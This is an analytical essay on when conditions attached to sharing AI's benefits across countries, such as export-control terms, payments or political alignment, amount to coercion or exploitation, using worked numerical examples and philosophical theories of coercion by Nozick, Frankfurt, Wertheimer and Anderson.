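# When conditions on sharing the benefits of AI become coercive

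## What is offered, by whom, and on what conditions

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means efforts to widen international access to AI's benefits. The supplier is a government or company that controls something others want, such as the specialised chips AI runs on, a powerful model or the profits from one. The recipient is the party in another country that might get part of it. Suppliers often ask for something in return, such as inspections, a payment, diplomatic support or a promise not to build rival systems.

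Some of these demands look like ordinary prudence or trade. Critics have called others coercive, meaning roughly that the supplier forces the recipient to agree, or exploitative, meaning that the supplier takes unfair advantage of the recipient's position. Both charges are hard to assess because a recipient that accepts even a harsh offer may end up with more than it had before. Moral and legal philosophers have long debated whether someone can be wronged by an offer that leaves them better off, and the trade in AI has produced new cases of this problem.

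### Who controls advanced AI

Training or running an advanced model requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A single company dominates at each of several points in the supply chain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and Nvidia, the American chip designer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index.

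Ownership of the finished chips is nearly as lopsided. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. The gap between the United States and China is smaller for models than for chips. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China.

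A government that owns no chips can still be a supplier, because export controls let it decide whether a company may deal with foreigners at all. These laws forbid selling a good or giving access to it abroad without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, records that the order lasted from 12 to 30 June. The supplier is therefore often a company and a state acting together, and sometimes several states. The US has had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because parts of the supply chain run through them.

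Supply is less concentrated than this suggests for countries that only want to use AI. Using AI takes far fewer resources than building it, and Dennis and colleagues noted in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models close to the frontier. A country that wants a chatbot for its clinics has more options than one that wants to train its own leading model. A supplier's power therefore depends a good deal on what the recipient wants.

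### What suppliers can share, and why they would

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production.

- **Development resources** are the inputs: compute, technical talent, data, and information about how to train a model. States could pool compute, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries.
- **Access to models** covers applications, paid connections through which other software can call on a model, and models that anyone may download. A company could charge less in poorer countries, or a state could finance exports of its own industry's systems, as Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*.
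- **Money** could reach recipients through foreign aid, a global fund, shares in AI companies, or windfall sharing, a company's commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits.

Price alone can prevent access. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of one leading model in early 2025 (a million units of text in, a million out) cost about $18. That was very little in the United States, but about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, so the figures are dated, but they show why a subsidy can matter to a recipient even where the sale is allowed.

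The form of the benefit also affects how much control the supplier keeps afterwards. A cloud provider can expand, reduce or end access, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and money already paid out is the recipient's to spend. Conditions on a cloud contract are therefore much easier to enforce than conditions on a gift of cash.

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits. The first is inclusive growth. AI could raise productivity and improve health care and schooling in low- and middle-income countries, but without help those gains may arrive late or go mostly to the rich. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it sees fit, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win allies, expand its companies' markets, draw other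 countries into safety agreements, or make them less inclined to race for the frontier themselves.

These motives conflict, most visibly over conditions. A donor who cares only about growth has no obvious reason to demand diplomatic support, but a donor with geopolitical aims may share benefits in order to get it. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among five dangers of benefit sharing. (The others are redundancy, unworkability, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and constraints from great-power rivalry.) They worry that leading states could use benefit sharing to force poorer countries into deals that are "sub-optimal" or, over time, harmful to them. They add that the same effect may look like an advantage to someone with geopolitical aims.

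That description conflates coercion with other problems. People often accept sub-optimal deals without anyone coercing them, and a deal can cause long-term harm simply because both sides misjudged it. The report surveys policy options and leaves the analysis of coercion to others.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to the vocabulary itself, arguing that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that talk of "benefits" seems to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They expect benefit sharing to work much like foreign aid, as another area of rivalry between the United States and China. Wiaterek also co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which defines benefit sharing as fair distribution and access "under conditions of safety" and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. That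 definition makes safety conditions part of sharing, but it cannot show that any particular condition is fair to the country that must meet it.

### Four kinds of condition

The conditions that suppliers now impose, or that analysts have proposed, fall into four kinds according to what the recipient has to do.

Safety and security conditions require the recipient to guard against theft, resale or misuse. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, agreed to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the buyer must screen its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The agency calls its terms "security requirements", but one of them, that the sale must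 not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, looks more like industrial policy.

**Payment or investment.** The recipient pays cash or invests in the supplier's economy. When the United States made those H200 sales possible, it also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. If chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before going on to China, a US tariff can act as a charge on the sale to China.

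**Political alignment.** The recipient must be, or become, an ally of the supplier. In August 2026 the US State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). The criteria for being an ally may be changing. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the White House as now judging partners by how they can help it win the AI race. Dennis and colleagues expect some exchanges of AI for diplomatic support to stay implicit, which makes it hard to tell whether a supplier is setting a condition or just habitually favouring its allies.

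Some recipients get access to AI on the condition that they limit their own AI development. Dennis and colleagues mention bans on developing competing models and requirements to use only the supplier's cloud. The limits can also apply to the recipient's customers. Under a US rule of November 2026, data centres abroad must check who owns the companies they serve, so that firms from "countries of concern" cannot train advanced models on American chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

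A condition can fall into two categories. Software that monitors a data centre for dangerous training runs is a safety measure, but it may also stop the recipient from becoming a competitor. Dennis and colleagues similarly note that restrictions against misuse can concentrate power even when no one intends it. A supplier's stated reason for a condition is therefore a poor guide to its effects.

### A worked example

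Suppose a recipient has an income of 100 without access to AI and 110 with it, before paying for that access. Providing access costs the supplier 2. On an open market with several competing suppliers, the price is 3, so the recipient ends up with 107.

Access creates 10 units of income at a cost of 2, leaving 8 units for the parties to divide. Any price between 2 and 10 leaves both better off than no deal, and at the open-market price the recipient gets 7 of the 8 units. Non-monetary conditions can be treated the same way if they have a cost. If the price is *p* and a condition costs the recipient *c*, the recipient ends with 110 − *p* − *c*. If the condition is worth *v* to the supplier, the supplier gains *p* + *v* − 2.

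| Terms | Recipient's final income | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 0 |
| Price of 2, the cost of supply | 108 | 0 |
| Price of 3, the open-market price | 107 | 1 |
| Price of 3, plus a condition that costs the recipient 4 | 103 | 1 + *v* |
| Price of 9 | 101 | 7 |

The offer that leaves the recipient at 103 is a gain of 3 compared with having no AI, but a loss of 4 compared with an open market. Both figures are correct, and a supplier and a critic can each cite one in good faith. The condition may also waste value. If the recipient loses 4 from it and the supplier gains only 1, they have 5 units to share between them instead of 8. That waste could still be worth accepting if the condition protects people outside the deal, whose safety is not counted in the table.

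The example is highly simplified. It treats a whole country as one person with one income. It covers a single period, so nobody comes to depend on the supplier. It also assumes that both sides know the figures, when real negotiators know much less.

### Three separate questions

When a recipient accepts one of these proposals, we can ask whether the supplier coerced or exploited the recipient, and whether the condition is justified all the same. Coercion is about pressure on the choice, so the evidence for it is what the supplier did beforehand and what it would do after a refusal. Exploitation is about unfair advantage, so costs, prices and the division of the gains matter, even when both sides accept the deal and profit from it. Whether the condition is justified depends on all of the relevant considerations, including the risks to people who are not party to the deal.

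Whether a deal is coercive, whether it is exploitative, and whether it is justified are separate questions that can have different answers. Suppose a supplier has long sold access at 3 and now threatens to stop unless the recipient closes a laboratory that is making biological weapons. This is fairly plainly coercion, but the price is fair and most people would think the threat justified. Now suppose a supplier has threatened nobody, has done nothing to keep competitors away, and charges 9 because it is the only seller. The recipient gains 1 and the supplier gains 7. Exploitation is the more natural complaint here, although a defender of the deal will reply that the recipient is still better off than with no sale. Even someone who accepts the complaint might think the price justified if the revenue pays for safeguards that nobody else will fund.

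A condition can also be indefensible even if it does not wrong the recipient. Suppose the supplier offers access at cost, for 2, provided that the recipient's government hands over the names of exiled dissidents, and the government gladly agrees. Nobody has coerced or exploited that government, but the dissidents are victims. At the other extreme, a supplier that shuts out every competitor and then demands a price of 9 could be accused of both coercion and exploitation, and would need a very good reason for its actions.

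Dennis and colleagues come close to separating the question of whether an arrangement is coercive from whether it is justified when they write that even well-intentioned safety measures could be coercive "to some extent". Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for the sake of global security, and the treaty has left a lasting and increasingly resented inequality between them and the nuclear powers. A defender of a similar bargain for AI could admit that it involves coercion and argue that the danger justifies it, while an opponent could accept that every state signed freely and still object to the terms.

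## Telling a threat from an offer

Suppose the recipient in the worked example buys AI on the open market at a price of 3 and has a final income of 107. The supplier then adds a condition that would cost the recipient another 3. If the recipient agrees, it ends with 104. If it refuses, it loses access and falls to 100. The recipient will probably call this a threat, since refusing would cost it 7. The supplier can answer that nobody is obliged to sell the recipient AI, and that accepting the condition leaves it with more than the 100 a country has without AI.

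Most philosophers who write about coercion think that threats coerce and offers do not, so a good deal depends on which description is correct.

### Nozick's conditions

The modern debate starts from "Coercion", an article that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He asked what must be true for one party, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A. He took over a definition from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré and repaired it case by case. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, sets out the conditions he arrived at, which come to roughly this:

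1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that this is a threat.
2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive choice for Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q refrains from A.
5. Q refrains at least partly in order to escape the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
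7. Q believes that doing A and suffering the consequence would be worse than complying and avoiding it.

The requirement that Q know of the threat excludes misunderstandings. If P shouts that Q will die if he takes another step, intending to shoot him, but Q sees a loose rock overhead and takes the words as friendly advice, Q stands still out of caution and P has not coerced him. The clause about Q's reasons excludes someone who understands the threat but complies because he would hate to upset P. The comparison at the end of the list excludes threats that merely make an action pointless. If P says he will switch off his hearing aid if Q says another word, Q may stop talking, but the only consequence of carrying on would have been that P could not hear him.

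P must have chosen the consequence partly because it makes refusal worse for Q, but P need not want Q to comply. The handout illustrates this with a case adapted from Nozick. A robber has bet that his victim will refuse to hand over money, and he intends to kill a victim who refuses. The robber hopes for a refusal, but a victim who hands over the money has surely been coerced.

The same requirement separates threats from warnings. An employer tells his workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if he would rather keep it open and commits to closing it only to sway the vote, and a warning if he would close a unionised factory anyway. Cases where he would close it anyway but speaks up to influence the vote are disputed. The distinction matters for AI because the supplier is often a company and a state together. A cloud company that tells a foreign customer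 that its export licence will lapse without an inspection may only be passing on a warning. The proposal to examine comes from the government that wrote the rule to get the inspection.

Nozick's list also requires that coercion succeed. If a recipient turns down the terms and falls to 100, it has suffered a loss, but the supplier has only attempted to coerce it. Most theorists agree. A minority treats coercion as a technique that someone can use whether or not it works, and their view seems a better fit for judging a supplier's policy, since a supplier may send the same letter to ten governments, of which six give in.

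### The slave case and the two baselines

The list relies on the word "threat", but an ordinary sale has the same logical form as a robbery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* (by Scott Anderson, who has a rival theory) points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure, since in both cases Q dies unless Q pays.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline. Under the procedure in Anderson's entry, a proposal is a threat if whichever outcome Q likes less, that of agreeing or that of refusing, is worse than the baseline. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their wallets are not normally harmed for it. The travel agent makes an offer because a customer who refuses just goes without the holiday, as people who don't buy one normally do.

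Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Those words can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener therefore distinguishes a statistical, or expected, baseline from a moral one. The two usually coincide, but they differ in Nozick's best-known case.

A slave owner beats a man every morning, whatever the man does. One day the owner says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the man performs some task. The proposal is an offer when measured from the expected baseline, because the man would be beaten anyway if he refused and gains by agreeing. But nobody may beat or own him, so refusing leaves him far worse off than he should be, which makes the proposal a threat when measured from the moral baseline. Nozick thought that the owner plainly coerces the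 man, and most readers have agreed. The handout expresses less certainty, and favors using a morally neutral baseline and calling the proposal an immoral offer.

Under the expected baseline, mistreatment that goes on long enough becomes normal. A supplier could therefore cut a country off, wait a year or two, and then present access on hard terms as a favour. It is unclear how long the supplier would have to wait. The US order that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. Halfway through, a customer abroad and an official could have disagreed about whether access or the ban was normal.

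When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world where nobody beats him, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat. In Nozick's other case, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also beat someone up. We may suppose that the dealer morally should not sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the expected baseline applies and this proposal is also a threat.

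Since people generally prefer whichever course of events leaves them better off, the rule usually selects the higher baseline. A recipient can therefore call a proposal a threat if refusing would leave it with less than it used to get or less than it ought to get. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences decide the matter when the baselines diverge, they should also decide it when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Workers would like pay without work and households would like free electricity, so Gorr's rule implies that an employer coerces a shirker by threatening to dismiss him, and that a utility coerces a household by threatening to disconnect it for not paying. A government that would like free chips could likewise claim coercion whenever a supplier charged for them.

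### Frankfurt's merchant

In 1973, Harry Frankfurt criticized the part of Nozick's account that rests on past dealings. If a merchant raises a price he has charged for years, his customers are worse off than in the normal course of events. By Nozick's test he has threatened them, but he has only made them a worse offer.

*Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, calls Frankfurt's alternative the "subtraction baseline". We ask how the recipient would have fared if the proposer had never intervened. A customer whose baker raises the price of bread is no worse off than if the baker had never opened a shop. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, draws a slightly different lesson from the same case, asking what customers could do for themselves without the proposal. If another shop sells bread for less, the price rise is merely unattractive, whatever the baker charged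 last year.

A test that asked only whether the recipient would be worse off without the proposer would excuse every monopolist, because a monopolist's customers would have even less without him. Frankfurt therefore allows that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. The recipient must be unable to get the good readily elsewhere, need it to prevent a serious loss of welfare, and face an unfair or improper price. The dealer who demands that a customer assault someone in return for a dose meets all of these conditions, but a baker on a street full of bakeries does not, because customers can easily buy bread elsewhere.

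The word "improper" makes the account depend on morality again, and Zimmerman thinks a case of Daniel Lyons's refutes that account. A donor has supported a college for years without being obliged to. He now says he will stop unless the college admits more women, which, we may suppose, justice requires anyway. He takes no improper advantage of anyone, but Zimmerman says he makes a coercive threat.

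The donor example is less decisive than it seems. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt about the merchant could say that the donor has also only changed the terms on which he gives, and that the college feels threatened because it had come to count on the money. This uncertainty in our intuitions matters because companies that subsidise AI for poorer countries are in much the same position as the donor.

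Frankfurt also held that a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot resist and does not want to act on. Few others require this. A finance ministry that compares 104 with 100 and recommends signing is not acting on an irresistible desire, and by this test hardly any agreement between states would involve coercion.

### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the leading statement of a moralised account, which holds that identifying coercion requires first making a moral judgement. P's proposal to Q must meet two tests to be coercive. First, it must be wrongful, in that P proposes to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, usually by violating Q's rights. Second, Q must have no reasonable choice but to give in, so that Q is entitled to do so and to escape the normal consequences.

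Whether Q may give in depends on what P demands as well as on what P threatens. Kiener compares two people who are threatened. One must kill someone or have his flowers trampled, and the other must damage a car or lose an arm. Only the second could be entitled to comply. Similarly, a supplier's wrongful threat to withhold a software update does not excuse a government that hands over the names of dissidents to get it.

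Wertheimer worked largely from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures, and he doubted that one set of conditions could cover everything. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout, gives the example that pressure strong enough to invalidate a confession may not relieve someone of responsibility for an act. Wertheimer was also flexible about the baseline used to tell a threat from an offer. Suppose A finds B drowning and proposes to rescue him for $10,000. This is an offer compared with what will otherwise happen to B, but if A has a duty to rescue B, it is a threat compared with what A ought to do.

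Wertheimer let the choice of baseline depend on the question at issue, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* suggest that on his view questions about wrongdoing and responsibility call for the moral baseline. Whether A is making a threat then depends on whether A has a duty to help B. If A would not violate B's rights by walking past, A can ask for any sum in return for helping without threatening B.

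### Does coercion have to be wrong?

An employer who says "Sleep with me or I'll fire you" seems to coerce the employee, but one who says "Do your job or I'll fire you" does not. The threatened loss is the same, so defenders of moralised accounts conclude that the difference must lie in whether the proposal is legitimate. Their opponents reply with the example of a robber and a police officer who each point a gun at someone and demand obedience. The officer is in the right, but he seems to coerce just as much as the robber does.

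Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, develops the police case further. States claim the authority to stop private groups from enforcing their will on others at gunpoint, even when the groups' purposes are as good as the state's. The natural explanation is that these groups are using coercion. We can give that explanation only if "coercion" names the technique, whether or not the cause is good.

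The dispute affects how we describe justified pressure over AI. Suppose a supplier threatens to end its sales unless the recipient closes a laboratory that is making biological weapons. If the supplier is entitled to stop supplying such a country, ending the sales leaves the recipient no worse off than it ought to be, so on a strict moralised account there is no coercion to justify. William Edmundson reaches a parallel conclusion about the enforcement of just laws. Wertheimer and several others accept that coercion can be justified, and one way to allow for this is to require only that the threatened act be of a kind that normally wrongs people. Shooting someone is clearly an act of that kind, but it is much less clear whether ending a sale is.

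Zimmerman's main complaint is that moralised accounts give the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. He thinks coercion is normally wrong because it undermines freedom. The robber's victim acts unfreely because he strongly wants not to have to choose between his money and his life, and we can see this without first asking about anyone's rights.

Zimmerman also worries that a moralised account would leave the concept of coercion with little use. Socialists and free-market liberals argue over whether employers coerce low-paid workers because both sides think that coercion would count against the employers. On a moralised account, they must first settle whether the employers act wrongly, and after that they have no reason to ask about coercion. He grants that both sides could be mistaken about what they are arguing over, so this worry does not settle the matter. A related objection is that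 the account is circular, because the deal would be wrong because it is coercive and coercive because it is wrong.

Defenders of moralised accounts can often escape the circle, because the wrong of the threatened act is separate from the wrong of coercion. Suppose the supplier has a five-year contract to sell at 3 and threatens to break it. Breaking the contract is wrong whatever the supplier wants in return, so we can call the proposal a threat without first deciding whether it is coercive. If the recipient also has no reasonable alternative, its consent does not bind it. Coercion requires more than a wrongful threat, because a supplier can wrongfully threaten something too trivial to release anyone from an agreement. Wertheimer's requirement that the recipient be entitled to give in rules out coercion in such cases.

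This reply is weaker when there is no contract and the supplier is free to stop selling at any time. Critics then object that the supplier is using that freedom to extract a concession. Blackmail has the same structure, since anyone may report a crime to the police but may not demand money for keeping quiet. Some defenders of moralised theories therefore count a proposal as illegitimate when it "unduly" (Kiener's word) connects a permissible act to a demand. They still need to explain "unduly" in a way that doesn't just mean "coercively".

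Stephen White argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that a coercive threat makes the victim responsible for preventing an outcome that should not be the victim's responsibility. This idea works well for a man who threatens to harm himself unless his partner stays. It is harder to apply to exports, because buyers are normally responsible for turning down a seller's terms. Political conditions on access to AI will often be of this type, and in those cases the charge of circularity has some force.

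The argument from consent is stronger. A worker who promises to do her job because she would otherwise lose it is bound by that promise, but a worker who agrees to sex for the same reason has not validly consented. The pressure is equal in both cases, so pressure alone cannot explain the difference. According to Kiener, defenders of non-moralised accounts of coercion often admit that they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent.

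Still, this does not show that only a moralised account of coercion can explain why the consent is invalid. The argument needs a moral premise linking the pressure to the invalid consent, and we can build that premise into the definition of coercion. But we can also define coercion neutrally, add that it invalidates consent only when it is wrongful, and reach the same verdict on both workers. The neutral definition has a practical advantage in disputes about AI, because the parties might agree that a supplier is coercing someone long before they agree on what it owes, and they could then ask the supplier for its justification.

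### Anderson's account of power

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) offers a largely neutral definition of this sort. Anderson thinks that philosophers since Nozick have concentrated on the pressure victims feel and neglected what enables anyone to apply it. On his account, P coerces Q by creating or using a large difference in power to restrict what Q can do. Imprisonment is a central case, although it falls outside Nozick's definition because a guard who locks a cell door makes no proposal. Anderson can identify the central cases without a baseline or a judgement about whether P is justified.

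He takes violence as his model of coercion but extends the account to economic power. A refusal to trade can coerce when one seller, or a few acting together, can keep someone from getting goods needed for many activities or for a few crucial ones. His examples include food, water, housing, banking and medical care, and he suggests that the power to exclude people from payment services may be a newer one. Where many sellers compete, a refusal is mostly an inconvenience. Advanced chips might belong on the list for a country that wants to train its own leading model, but probably not for one that only wants a chatbot and can download it.

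Anderson also explains why some threats are believable. Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if Jones refuses. Whether Jones has much reason to pay depends on whether he could lock the car in a garage, what Smith would lose by carrying out the threat, whether Jones could retaliate, and whether the police would help. None of these facts is part of the threat itself. In the worked example, a supplier that ends its sales loses a profit of 1, while the recipient loses 7. The recipient should take the threat seriously because the supplier would lose so much less by carrying it out.

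### The fall from 107 to 100

We can use the figures to find exactly where the verdict changes, but we can't tell from them alone whether the foreign minister or the negotiator is right.

| Baseline | If the recipient refuses (100) | If it accepts (104) | The proposal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107: trade continues as before | 7 worse off | 3 worse off | a threat |
| 102: the supplier owes a basic service worth 2 | 2 worse off | 2 better off | a throffer |
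| 100: no access to AI | no change | 4 better off | an offer |

"Throffer" is the philosopher Hillel Steiner's word for a proposal that promises a gain for accepting and threatens a loss for refusing. Here any baseline between 100 and 104 makes the proposal a throffer. Under the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, throffers count as threats because the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. The negotiator therefore has to defend a baseline of 100 or lower. If the supplier owes the recipient even slightly more than nothing, it has made a threat, though possibly a mild one.

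The rival accounts call for different facts.

| Account | What we need to find out | When the supplier threatens or coerces |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | What trade was normal, what the supplier ought to do, and which of these the recipient prefers | The preferred baseline is above 100 (and, for coercion, the recipient gives in because of the threat) |
| Frankfurt | What the recipient would have without the supplier's intervention, and whether the supplier has it in its power | It would have more than 100, or it depends on the supplier for something it needs and faces unfair terms |
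| Wertheimer | Whether the supplier may end the trade, and whether the recipient has a reasonable alternative to signing | The answer to both is no |
| Anderson | Whether the supplier can close off other sources, and how much the country could still do without them | It can, and the loss shuts down a wide range of activities or a few crucial ones |

On Nozick's account, a long-standing customer at 107 can easily argue that the letter is a threat. A country buying AI for the first time has no normal course of trade to point to, so if it received the same letter, it would have to argue from what the supplier owes it.

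Frankfurt's account raises the question of how one seller's refusal could reduce the recipient to 100. On an open market, the recipient would buy from a competitor and stay at 107. The supplier must therefore be able to stop competitors from selling too, for instance through an export control that reaches foreign companies. In that case, removing the supplier's intervention also removes the control and returns the recipient to 107. Zimmerman's defence of coercive offers rests on a similar idea. If there were never any competitors, removing the intervention leaves the recipient at 100, and the verdict depends on whether the terms are unfair.

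The supplier's ability to stop other sellers also matters on Anderson's account, but it does not settle the case. Losing 7 from an income of 107 is a loss of about 6.5%. That would be a deep recession, but most of the country's activity could continue. The case would be easier to judge if hospitals or banks had to close.

Zimmerman suggests measuring the pressure by how much better complying is for Q than refusing, and holds that P coerces Q only if this difference is at least some threshold *n*. He does not say how large *n* is, and admits he has no clear intuition about a man who threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless he is paid $199. The recipient has 104 if it signs and 100 if it refuses, a difference of 4. Harsher terms would make the difference smaller. If the condition took 6 from the recipient instead of 3, signing would leave it with 101, a difference of only 1. The pressure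 on a recipient can therefore fall as the terms get worse, so a measure of coercion can't also serve as a measure of unfairness.

We need to know what the supplier is free to do before we can use Wertheimer's account to tell whether 104 is a threat or an offer. The foreign minister has a case if the supplier has promised to keep selling, or has some duty to share AI, and the recipient has no reasonable alternative to signing. If the supplier may stop selling tomorrow for no reason, the negotiator is right and 104 is an offer, even if it is unwelcome.

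## What outsiders may already be owed

Suppose the supplier owes poor countries the basic AI service worth 2, free of charge, but offers it only in return for a vote at the United Nations. Relative to the moral baseline of 102, this is a threat, because the supplier is demanding a vote for something it already owes.

The supplier could avoid this by giving everyone the basic service and asking for the vote only in return for full access. A government that refused would then keep its 102 and lose nothing it had a claim to. So we need to know whether outsiders have a claim to any of AI's benefits and, if so, which ones.

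*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is perhaps the broadest defence of such a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing directly to build them. (Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies this would bind.) They don't think any single argument is enough, so they rely on several that overlap. This is a reasonable way to show that suppliers owe outsiders something, but it is less useful for finding a baseline, because each argument supports a claim to something different.

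### Bearing the risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask us to think of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If developers build machines far more capable than people and the transition goes badly, she could die along with everyone else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligent AI exposes everyone alive at the time to some risk of death.
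2. Most of them have not agreed to this risk and have no part in the project.
3. Fairness requires those who impose such a risk to give the people who bear it a commensurate share of the gains if things go well.
4. Everyone alive at the time therefore has a claim to some of the gains.

Compensation ordinarily comes after the harm, but after an AI catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore propose a "Risk Compensation Principle" that policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk of harm, especially when full compensation afterwards is impossible.

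In the worked example, suppose AI development gives the recipient a 2% chance of losing its whole income of 100. The expected loss is 2, so a payment of 2 in advance would put the moral baseline at 102. If the supplier pays only when things go well, it has to pay about 2.04, because there is a 2% chance that it never pays. These figures greatly oversimplify the problem, since they treat extinction as a loss of income and experts disagree widely about its probability.

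An obvious objection is that innovators also benefit strangers without charging them. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that making innovators pay for the risks they create, without crediting them for these benefits, could give them worse incentives than ignoring both. Perhaps new medicines and cheaper goods will reach the girl in Azerbaijan anyway, and will help her more than the risk harms her. This is a good reply, but a supplier that relies on it can't also claim a right to withhold those benefits. If cheap medicine is her compensation for the risk, the supplier must not make it conditional on her government's vote.

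By contrast, the girl has little reason to object to a safety condition, such as a rule that the recipient must protect a model from theft, because it lowers the risk her claim is based on.

### Supplying the data and labour

Developers train AI on text, images and research that huge numbers of people produced. They also depend on miners, teachers and power workers, and on taxpayers who fund universities. If people who contribute to a joint product deserve a fair return, and many of these contributors have not had one, those contributors have a claim on the income from AI.

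Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer two versions of this argument. The first concerns knowledge left by earlier generations, such as the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Anyone who draws on it joins a long cooperative practice and ought to give something back. The second concerns people who contribute now, none of whom should receive less than their fair share. The difference matters for the baseline because earlier contributors can no longer receive anything. A developer could give back to the practice of science by publishing its research or funding schools, without owing anything to a particular country. A living contributor who is treated unfairly has a more definite complaint.

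Global health has an unhappy precedent. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that poorer countries have given researchers access to their genetic resources, usually without getting a fair share of the resulting products, such as those used in pandemics. Such a country could fairly say that a supplier was selling it products it had helped create.

The main objection to the claim that outsiders are already owed something rests on property rights and investment. Developers spent enormous sums, risked failure, and paid their staff, suppliers and taxes. Much of what they used without paying was free for anyone to use. Robert Nozick argued that receiving a benefit does not by itself oblige us to pay for it. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, he denies that you must give up a day when your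 turn comes.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve a larger return than anyone else, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all of the benefit. On this view, a developer's investment can justify a profit but doesn't cancel the claims of other contributors.

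The argument is weaker when it claims to cover everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider fishers, young children and the people of remote islands, and suggest that sharing widely is the best practical course because nobody can measure each person's contribution. But contributions that are hard to measure may still be far from equal. A country with many data workers and a large presence on the web seems to have a better claim than one with neither. The poorest countries, whose languages are often rare online, might have the weakest claim.

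### Severe need

An argument from need avoids that result, because it doesn't ask what anyone contributed.

1. People have a claim to what they need for a minimally decent life, including food, health care and basic education.
2. Sometimes a technology is the only way to provide these things, or the best feasible one.
3. When a government cannot or will not provide them, the duty passes to others who can.
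4. An AI supplier is sometimes able to do so at a modest cost.

Even philosophers who are sceptical about global justice tend to accept that we owe outsiders something. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote Thomas Nagel's remark that "there is some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings" who face starvation or early death from easily preventable disease.

They also tell the story of the Chamberlens, London barber-surgeons who developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. To protect their business, the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in births they might have survived with it. If a Chamberlen agreed to attend a dying woman only on the condition that her husband support his candidate for Parliament, most of us would call this a threat, because he has the only instrument that could save her and using it would be very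 little trouble for him.

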